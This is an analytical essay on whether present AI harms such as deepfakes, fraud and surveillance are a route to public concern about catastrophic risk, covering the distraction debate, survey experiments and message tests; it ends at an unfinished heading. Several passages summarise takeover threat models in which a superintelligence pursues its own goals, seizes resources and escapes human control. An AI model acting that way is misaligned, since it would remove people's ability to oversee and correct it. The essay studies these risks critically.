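# Near-term AI harms as a route to concern about catastrophic risk

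## Present harms, catastrophic risks and the claims that connect them

Criminals already use artificial intelligence (AI) for fraud and blackmail, and abusers use it to make sexual images of people without their consent. Many researchers also fear that more capable systems will help someone kill millions of people, or will escape human control altogether. Campaigners, academics and legislators disagree about how these present harms relate to the feared catastrophes. Some see the present harms as an early sign of the larger danger, and as the best way to get the public to care about it. Others make the distraction argument, which holds that concern about either one takes attention and money from the other.

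A present harm is damage that AI systems are already doing to people. For example, a girl is harmed when her classmates use an app to turn her photograph into a fake nude. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey guided by more than 100 experts, lists such images among the well-documented harms. It adds that there is still little systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are.

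Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes death or lasting damage on the scale of a whole society or more. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths and severe disruption of the global order as examples of such harm. If a terrorist group used an AI system to help engineer a virus that killed five million people, that would be a catastrophe in this sense.

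Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The five million deaths would not qualify, because humanity would recover. The usual example of an existential risk is a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, that pursues its own goals and that nobody can switch off. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, follow the philosopher Toby Ord in counting anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential. A worldwide dictatorship that AI surveillance made impossible to overthrow would therefore qualify, even if humanity survived.

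### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Writers on AI often call present harms "near-term" and catastrophic ones "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) compared definitions of these terms and found that they draw four different distinctions: how capable the AI must be, when its effects occur, how certain they are and how extreme they are. One definition they quote uses dates to define near-term issues but the AI's capability to define long-term ones.

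Near-term and long-term harms can overlap. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that unjust decisions by today's algorithms could entrench inequality for a very long time. A "long-term" danger could also arrive while a "near-term" one continues. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) observes that bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future.

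Arguments about AI have sometimes confused how severe a risk is with how soon it might arrive. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on its coming soon.

Three claims link present harms to catastrophic risk. The evidential claim is that present harms are evidence that developers and governments fail to control AI. The causal claim is that present harms grow into a catastrophe or weaken the defences against one. The political claim is that people angry about present harms will back rules to prevent catastrophe. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two are false.

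### The evidential claim

The evidential claim is attractive because of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks comes in slowly. Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, but they leave society exposed if they wait. Researchers cannot study a catastrophe in advance, but they can observe how companies and governments behave when AI does smaller damage.

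Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw the inference from surveillance. They cite Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found that even democracies with strong legal traditions and robust oversight often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen question whether states that cannot meet their own standards with current systems could cope with more powerful ones, and whether less democratic states would honour a treaty. The companies' record raises similar doubts. According to Bengio and colleagues, most efforts to manage the risks of AI were still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices law. Bristow and colleagues find that researchers who study present harms and those who worry about extinction both distrust the companies.

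This evidence is about institutions, and it is only a loose guide even to them, because their effort depends on the stakes. A state that tolerates a good deal of petty fraud may still guard its plutonium well. The evidence is weaker still on whether anyone can control the machines themselves. MIRI holds that many of the problems in giving a superintelligence the right goals do not appear in weaker systems, so developers would have to solve them on "the first critical try". If that is right, a company that stops its chatbot from producing sexual images has learned almost nothing about controlling a superintelligence. Failure would be more informative, because a company that cannot keep a weak system within bounds has little reason to be confident that it can control a strong one.

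### The causal claim

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. Decisive risk is the chance of an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently cripples it. The standard example is a superintelligence that seizes the world's resources to pursue its goal of making paperclips. Accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms that weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

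Kasirzadeh describes an imaginary 2040 to show how harms might accumulate. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance has spread to democracies. Society still functions until an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, governments facing crises at home cannot coordinate with each other, and regional conflicts widen into larger wars. Each harm matters mainly because it makes the next one worse, and a society with stable markets and some trust in its institutions might have recovered from the same blackout.

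The scenario makes such a collapse conceivable but does not include a probability for it. The least supported part of the argument is that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic showed how fast trouble spreads, but not that the damage lasts forever. Accumulation is therefore a better argument for catastrophic risk than for existential risk, and Kasirzadeh allows for that weaker reading.

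Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in the scenario only ever makes matters worse. Nobody in it organises effective opposition, whereas English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have bargained and struck for limits on AI. The objection is slightly too strong, because Kasirzadeh's sketch of the accumulative path includes local recoveries, and citizens in the paper resist surveillance, although their resistance only provokes more of it. Still, the lack of effective opposition is a real gap, because the political claim depends on present harms moving people to act. The more people act, the less likely those harms are to accumulate unopposed, as the causal claim requires.

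Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen defend a more modest version, based on Ord's idea of an existential risk factor. This is a state of affairs that may pose no existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves humanity less able to respond to one. The standard example is war between great powers, which could push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the AI of 2022 was already such a factor, because social media algorithms that spread false claims about vaccines make the next pandemic harder to contain, and rivalry between states over AI raises the odds of nuclear war.

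In this account, a virus or a bomb causes the catastrophe, and AI makes it more likely. That is easier to believe than a collapse from accumulated harms alone, but the size of AI's contribution is harder to judge. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not quantify any of their pathways, so a factor that raised some risk from 1% to 1.1% would fit their account as well as one that doubled it. They also leave aside the ways AI might reduce existential risks, so its net effect is unclear.

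The main objection to the causal claim is that humans could lose control of a superintelligence without a build-up of smaller harms. MIRI argues that companies are trying to build AI that can do anything a human can, and that progress will not stop at the human level. It expects systems that capable to pursue goals persistently, and says developers do not know how to give them the right ones. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with no humans able to interfere, so MIRI expects the outcome to be human extinction. None of these steps involves deepfakes, unemployment or surveillance, so on this argument solving all three problems would leave the danger unchanged.

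If MIRI is right, the causal claim cannot cover all catastrophic risk. Kasirzadeh does not say that it does, and calls for central oversight of advanced AI alongside wider monitoring of accumulating harms. The claim still applies to pandemics, wars and social breakdown. It also applies in part to superintelligence, because a race between states or companies, which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen count among the effects of current AI, tempts developers to skimp on safety.

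### The political claim

The political claim does not need present harms to cause anything except anger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, makes the case that mobilising people around everyday concerns can raise the political salience of AI and create "policy demand" for structural measures. Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems that matter to them, as distinct from what they think about it. Written out, the claim is a chain:

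harm → salience → demand for rules → rules that also cover catastrophic risk

People have to notice a harm and connect it with AI before it becomes salient. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains why this is harder with gradual harms: no single moment draws attention to them, they have other contributing causes, and researchers need long observation to measure them. Someone who grows more isolated while using a chatbot may be isolated because of it, or may have turned to it because they were already isolated. A fake nude has a victim, a date and a picture, unlike a slow decline in entry-level hiring. People can also blame AI before its role is established. Jedlička notes that public beliefs about the cause of layoffs matter more than the actual cause. Even a harm that everyone has noticed may rank below rent and food prices among people's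 concerns.

The next step is for people who care about a harm to demand rules on AI. They may instead want prison for the individual offender or a phone ban at school, or decide that nothing can be done. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025), who campaigns for a pause in AI development, attacks the hope that small disasters will win over the public by themselves, calling it a "fantasy of easy, free support". If Elmore is right, something besides the harm has to turn concern into a demand for rules, and campaigners are the obvious candidates.

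The last claim fails if the rules are too narrow. A law that punishes people who make sexual deepfakes does not restrict the training of a superintelligence. Making developers liable for what their models do, or requiring them to test models before release, might address both problems. A narrow law may also satisfy the public and end pressure for a broader one. A harm can even produce demand for more AI. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine that after a terrorist uses AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might argue that the real risk was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must now hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence.

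The political claim doesn't require a transfer of concern, meaning a rise in worry about catastrophic risk caused by attention to present harms, so its conditions are easier to meet. A mother can want developers held liable for what a chatbot told her son without ever having thought about extinction. But this also makes the resulting coalition fragile, because she has no particular reason to object if legislators bargain away the parts of a bill that deal with catastrophe.

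### How a harm grows

Both the causal and the political claim depend on which harms get bigger as AI improves. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat risk as a product of three things: how often someone sets off a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the size of the harm. For a harm that people commit on purpose, this becomes:

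**total damage = attempts × success rate × damage per success**

Capability, meaning what an AI system can do, mostly raises the success rate, because a more convincing fake fools more people. It can also raise the damage per success by bringing richer or better-defended victims within reach. Lower cost raises the number of attempts. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. A harm can therefore grow without any gain in capability if an existing model becomes cheap enough. Wider access also raises the number of attempts, because more people can try. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the 2026 safety report's statement that many deepfake tools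 are free or cheap, need no expertise and leave the user anonymous. Autonomy, the ability of a system to carry out long tasks without a person, raises the number of attempts because human working hours no longer limit them. It also raises the damage when the system follows up a success by itself.

Defences work on the same factors. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of fraudulent emails aimed at a company's staff. The company can make employees' contact details harder to find, which reduces the number of attempts, and train employees to spot the emails, which lowers the success rate. It can also plant misleading documents on its servers, so that what thieves steal is worth less.

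Suppose that fraudsters telephone elderly people and pose as a grandchild in trouble. Every number in this table is invented.

| Invented case | Attempts per year | Success rate | Damage per success | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10,000 | 1% | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| With AI | 100,000 | 3% | $3,000 | $9,000,000 |
| With AI and defences | 60,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $600,000 |

AI agents place ten times as many scam calls, a cloned voice triples the success rate, and the agents take 50% more money from each victim by keeping them talking longer. Because these increases multiply, total losses rise 45-fold. Telephone companies then block some of the calls, families agree on passwords and banks delay large transfers. These defences prevent 93% of the losses, but the remaining losses are still about three times what they were before AI.

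Estimates for real crimes suggest a similar spread across the factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. The AI of the time raised the estimated damage in seven of them, and no single factor played the key role. These estimates are structured guesses, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates at scale.

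A catastrophe fits the same formula with very different numbers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five groups a year try to release an engineered virus, each has a one in 1,000 chance of success, and a success kills five million people. The expected toll is 25,000 deaths a year, but in about 199 years out of 200 nobody dies. Officials can watch telephone fraud grow because it leaves a record every year, whereas the virus leaves none until it is too late. Growth in fraud is some evidence about the risk from the virus where the same fall in cost or gain in AI autonomy helps both kinds of criminal, but it is no evidence about whether AI has learned the virology.

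The formula also treats each attempt as separate, so it leaves out the accumulation that Kasirzadeh describes, in which one harm makes the next more likely to succeed. For a superintelligence that escapes control, an annual average means little, since one success would end the series of attempts. The formula also fits job losses poorly, because an employer who replaces a clerk with software is not attempting a harm. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method applies to diffuse risks such as labour market disruption, which work through cascading effects over time.

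## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge of distraction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

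Critics replied that talk of extinction drew attention away from damage that AI was already doing. Some had argued this before the statement appeared. On 15 May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to earlier warnings from Hinton and others by urging people to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. The Center for AI Safety had asked for attention to both extinction risk and present harms. In its press release, it called addressing the harms people were already feeling crucial, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. But the sentence that hundreds of people signed and reporters quoted included none of this.

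### The critics' case

*Nature* took up the argument in a June 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its two main complaints, as summarised in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), were that doomsday stories fed a race between nations to develop AI and that they let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. The editors also thought the stories suited technology companies, because the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*).

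Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made the same charge in Scientific American. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), they list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. They accuse corporate laboratories of using bad research to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". As an example of the result, they cite a meeting in the summer of 2023 at which AI executives gave President Joe Biden what they call "toothless voluntary commitments" on the most significant risks.

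Part of their essay rests on the claim that language models cannot reason, so an AI that goes rogue is a fantasy. Progress since 2023 has made that claim outdated, but the complaint about attention does not depend on it. Bender was still making that complaint in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that companies which warn about their own products are "saying 'look over here'" while they damage the environment and exploit workers.

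The charge that extinction talk serves AI companies is separate from the charge that it distracts, and either could be true alone. The critics also disagree about what the companies gain. *Nature*'s editors thought the talk weakened the case for regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), published on the day of the statement, reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a link between such talk and executives' own calls for regulation. It also noted that Facebook had asked for rules and then gained a say when legislators wrote them. The two suspicions are compatible if companies want weak regulation. Neither explains why so many academics signed, and a company's motive for mentioning a danger is poor evidence about whether the danger exists.

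AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, holds a more moderate version. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to making superintelligence, or AI with human-like general ability, the sole focus of debate. They say work on present and future risks could inform each other in theory, but they think longtermism hinders this in practice. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. On this view, if extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, even a 1% chance of it outweighs any injustice to people alive now.

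Some people do reason this way, but concern about extinction doesn't require it. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. The signatories of the 2023 statement asked for AI to rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war, not above everything else.

Loi and colleagues also explain why companies might be comfortable talking about superintelligence. If it stays under control, their profits are safe, and if it escapes control, profits will no longer matter. Warning about it therefore costs them nothing now, while answering for a discriminatory algorithm costs them money. This argument is persuasive as long as governments respond to the warnings with voluntary commitments. A government that took the warnings literally and stopped companies from training more powerful models would cost them far more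 than any rule on bias.

### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of the distraction argument from newspapers and blogs and rebuilt them as a formal argument. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so the group is not neutral. Their reconstruction runs as follows:

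1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy, while they argue for self-regulation;
   - AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks;
   - political leaders aim their bills at AI that may exist in future.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
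3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would detract from efforts to address present harms.

Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted investors, and the faster development that followed alarmed people. They add that more money could pay for work on both present and future risks.

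AI executives are prominent in the policy debate too, but academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement. Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. This weakens the claim that AI executives owe their influence to talk of extinction. They do seem unusual in warning publicly that their own product might cause human extinction.

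The evidence on how companies steer discussion is thin. Swoboda and colleagues offer two anecdotes, which are too few to show how the industry talks. In 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers also accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. Swoboda and colleagues make a better argument about incentives, which is that a company that frightens the public about future AI is likely to get more regulation of its current AI as well.

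Their case is stronger on legislation. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. The British AI Safety Summit of 2023 did emphasise existential risk, which Swoboda and colleagues consider natural for an international meeting. According to Brookings, international AI conferences focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit of 2025.

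Linking these effects to distraction assumes that attention is zero-sum, so that any attention one problem gains is taken from another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a large risk can also draw attention to smaller, related ones. They report that public interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, held steady or grew while concern about extinction rose. They concede some trade-offs. For example, removing bigoted text from a model's training data might reduce bias without reducing existential risk.

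Their reconstruction concludes only that extinction talk distracts, but *Nature*, in its headline, told people to stop talking. To get from the first claim to the second, a critic must also assume that whatever the talk diverts would do more good if devoted to present harms. Whether it would depends on how likely extinction is. If the chance is one in a billion, almost any diversion is a waste. Hoes and Gilardi, whose experiments appear below, give one in 20 as the median estimate in a survey of machine learning researchers, and at that probability a good deal of diversion might be worthwhile.

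Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, attacks the editorial on this point. *Big bang, low bar* takes its title from the principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather made the launch too dangerous, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

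Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten eight billion people. On this view, anyone who wants to set aside warnings from leading AI scientists must be extremely confident that those scientists are wrong. Price argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to justify such confidence.

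Price accepts that if the principle covered tiny probabilities, anyone could use it to stop anything by describing a large enough disaster, but answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. This rebuts the editorial's dismissiveness, but it doesn't settle whether concern about extinction distracts from near-term harms, because a risk can deserve attention and still take it from something else. Price thinks the two subjects belong together anyway, since regulators have to deal with both and separate specialists would use limited money inefficiently.

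### What extinction talk could divert

"Attention" covers at least four things: public worry, press coverage, money and researchers, and legislative time. A person can worry about killer viruses without worrying less about fake nudes, but a newspaper has one front page, a foundation can spend each dollar only once, and a parliament sits for a limited number of days. The distraction argument is therefore more plausible for institutions than for ordinary people.

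Press coverage of AI was alarming when the dispute began. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, which found that they tended to warn of "impending dangers" and that only 13% concerned positive uses. But those dangers could include cheating in exams as well as extinction. Even the category of existential risk can be broad. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of AI in the world's news media, it includes war and cyber conflict as well as human extinction. Showing that extinction warnings diverted attention from present harms would require counting stories about those harms before and after extinction became news. The statement also brought critics some coverage. The Los Angeles Times reported their suspicions in the same article as the warning.

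If concern about extinction takes anything away from work on present harms, it is most likely money. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They give no figure for research on present harms, and it is even harder to know how much that research would have received if Open Philanthropy had not been concerned about AI safety. The foundation grew out of a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, so it might otherwise have spent the money on something unrelated to technology, in which case work on present harms lost no funding. Swoboda and colleagues note that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding, which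 is reassuring, but they might otherwise have received more.

Most AI researchers seem not to have been preoccupied with extinction. Ananya Karanam of University College London read thousands of survey responses from AI researchers and found that only 3% worried most about long-term existential risk, which did not make the top ten concerns. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%, disinformation with 22.1% and dangerous capabilities with 21.6%. These concerns are hard to divide between a camp focused on present harms and one focused on future risks.

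Loi and colleagues suspect that legislators are easier to capture. They point to a fellowship through which Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is good evidence of access, but it does not show that the adviser's presence led Heinrich to neglect a bill on present harms. Newsom's veto is imperfect evidence on the other side, because California's legislature had already spent time on the bill.

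Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that rules such as audits and oversight can address present harms and catastrophic risk together, so the time legislators spend on them serves both purposes.

### Three experiments on public worry

Public worry is the only part of the dispute that researchers have tested by experiment. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online studies with a total of 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. They preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

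Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, used the same method each time. They had ChatGPT rewrite the headlines and opening lines of real news stories in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. One group of participants read five items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do.

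In Study 1, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans about *capability*, meaning how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. They realised that this question might confuse how probable a problem is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about *likelihood*, the chance that an outcome would occur within ten years, and *impact*, how significant it would be if it did. In Study 3, in June, they used all three measures with 4,800 Americans.

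The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines. A change of +0.25 means the headlines raised the average rating by a quarter of a point. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. With 69 hypotheses across the studies, some results would pass that test by luck, so Hoes and Gilardi also adjusted the P values upwards.

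| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
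| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read headlines about existential risk thought AI more capable of causing it. If the headlines had also distracted them from immediate risks, their ratings of those risks should have fallen. The only one that fell was perceived impact in Study 2, by 0.42 points, and the adjusted P value narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

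Critics had predicted something like that drop. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argued that misinformation and privacy hazards "look inconsequential when stacked up against human annihilation". Someone affected in this way would still expect the harms to happen but would think them less important, and Study 2 found that pattern, with likelihood up and impact down. Study 3 repeated the impact question with more people and found a small rise. Working back from its unadjusted P value of 0.45, the true effect probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, which puts a fall of 0.42 well outside the range.

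Study 3 was also the better test, because its participants rated every statement in each category, while those in Study 2 rated one picked at random. But Study 3 had no British participants, so it could have missed a contrast effect that occurs only in Britain. Chance seems a more likely explanation.

Participants in every group of Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that people are "much more worried" about present risks. The study's three measures do not quite support this, because none of them measured worry, and a person can think extinction unlikely and still worry about it. Oddly, participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones. Either they did not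 picture the end of humanity when they read the statements, or a ten-point scale is too narrow to show how much worse it would be than biased software.

The experiments show how five headlines affect people's answers in a single survey, and years of coverage might have a different effect. They did not measure grants, newspaper space or legislative time, where diversion is more plausible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted. It discusses them alongside the argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

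### Whether worries reinforce each other

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes existential risk seriously, thought the result should have surprised nobody. Mowshowitz argues that telling people about a new way in which AI is frightening tends to make the other ways seem more frightening, and reads the experiments as showing that news of existential risk clearly raised concern about immediate risks.

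The coefficients support the weaker conclusion that the headlines probably did not reduce concern about present harms by much. It is uncertain whether they increased it. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive, which is consistent with reinforcement, but only the +0.18 from Study 1 remains statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests. In Study 3, the same question gave +0.12, with an adjusted P value of 0.22.

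Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once accepted the distraction argument, said when the study was published that the argument had been a mistake. Narayanan had already changed position more than a year earlier, for a reason the experiments could not have shown. Since Biden's executive order, campaigners on AI ethics and on AI safety had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

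People who fear extinction sometimes make the distraction argument in reverse, complaining that attention to present harms crowds out the larger danger. Mowshowitz comes close to this, despite the general rule about reinforcement, by arguing that hostility in Washington to campaigns about bias has spread to the word "safety", so officials stop listening before anyone can explain existential risk to them. By contrast, GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark as saying that people concerned about existential risk "have to support those who are warning about immediate harms", to win them as allies for safety standards.

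Tegmark's advice summarizes the political claim, and the experiments might have tested part of it. One group read only about immediate harms. If its members had rated existential risk as more likely than the control group did, concern would have transferred from immediate harms to existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi plot this group's ratings, but the text of their article gives no estimate of the effect and no test of whether it differs from zero. It therefore omits the result most relevant to whether concern about present harms can lead to concern about catastrophe.

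The effect may not be the same in both directions. Someone who believes that AI could outwit and destroy humanity has an obvious reason to believe that it could also produce convincing lies. Learning that a hiring program rejects women gives someone reason to think that AI can be unfair and badly supervised, but much less reason to think that it could kill everyone. Hoes and Gilardi also found, in a factor analysis, that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters, so people do not simply have one general level of alarm about AI that any bad news will raise.

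The political claim could also hold if only demand for rules were affected, and Hoes and Gilardi collected data on this. They asked participants whether they would support a petition for responsible AI development and gave them the chance to sign one. In Study 2 they also asked about support for AI policies. These measures are closer to political action than a rating on a ten-point scale, but their article reports no results for any of them. Other researchers have since tested which messages move people to act. In the tests described in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction.

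## Message tests of 2025 and 2026: which AI harms move people to act

Many people who tell pollsters they are worried about AI have never acted on that worry. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, calls this the "mobilization gap" in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. Since October 2025, several groups have tested messages about AI harms to see which might move people to act. Extinction came last in both tests that ranked harms against each other.

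### A forced choice between messages

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to engage the public with AI risk, ran the American test jointly with the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. As *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes, they surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and the least compelling of four randomly selected messages. The organisations wanted to find out which messages would make people take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

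This method is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff (short for "maximum difference"). Its advantage over ordinary ratings is that nobody can call everything important. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it. Here is an example with invented numbers:

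| Invented message | Times shown | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take your job | 100 | 40 | 15 | +0.25 |
| Chatbots can harm children | 100 | 30 | 20 | +0.10 |
| AI could end humanity | 100 | 15 | 45 | −0.30 |

If people chose at random among four messages, each message would be picked as best about 25% of the time and as worst about 25% of the time, so its score would be near zero. In the test, participants saw each message 3.3 times on average, or about 3,500 times in total, so luck is unlikely to explain large differences.

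Jobs had the highest average score, and children came second. The three messages about children differed least from each other, which suggests that the theme works however a campaigner words it. Weapons did modestly well. Participants were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. The claim in the paper's abstract that existential risk did worst "across all demographics" is slightly overstated, because it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

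Messages about extinction also did worse in the test than messages about catastrophic risk in general. Messages about attacks with weapons of mass destruction, which could kill millions, did better than messages about inequality, a present harm. The weapons messages appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

Forced-choice questions rank the messages but don't measure how much any of them moves people. Participants chose one best and one worst message in each question, so some message had to come last even if all 18 were powerful. Participants were also guessing how they would behave, and the accompanying focus groups give a reason to doubt their guesses about jobs. People in those groups cared deeply about employment but rarely connected their own risk of losing work with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

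### Why extinction might leave people cold

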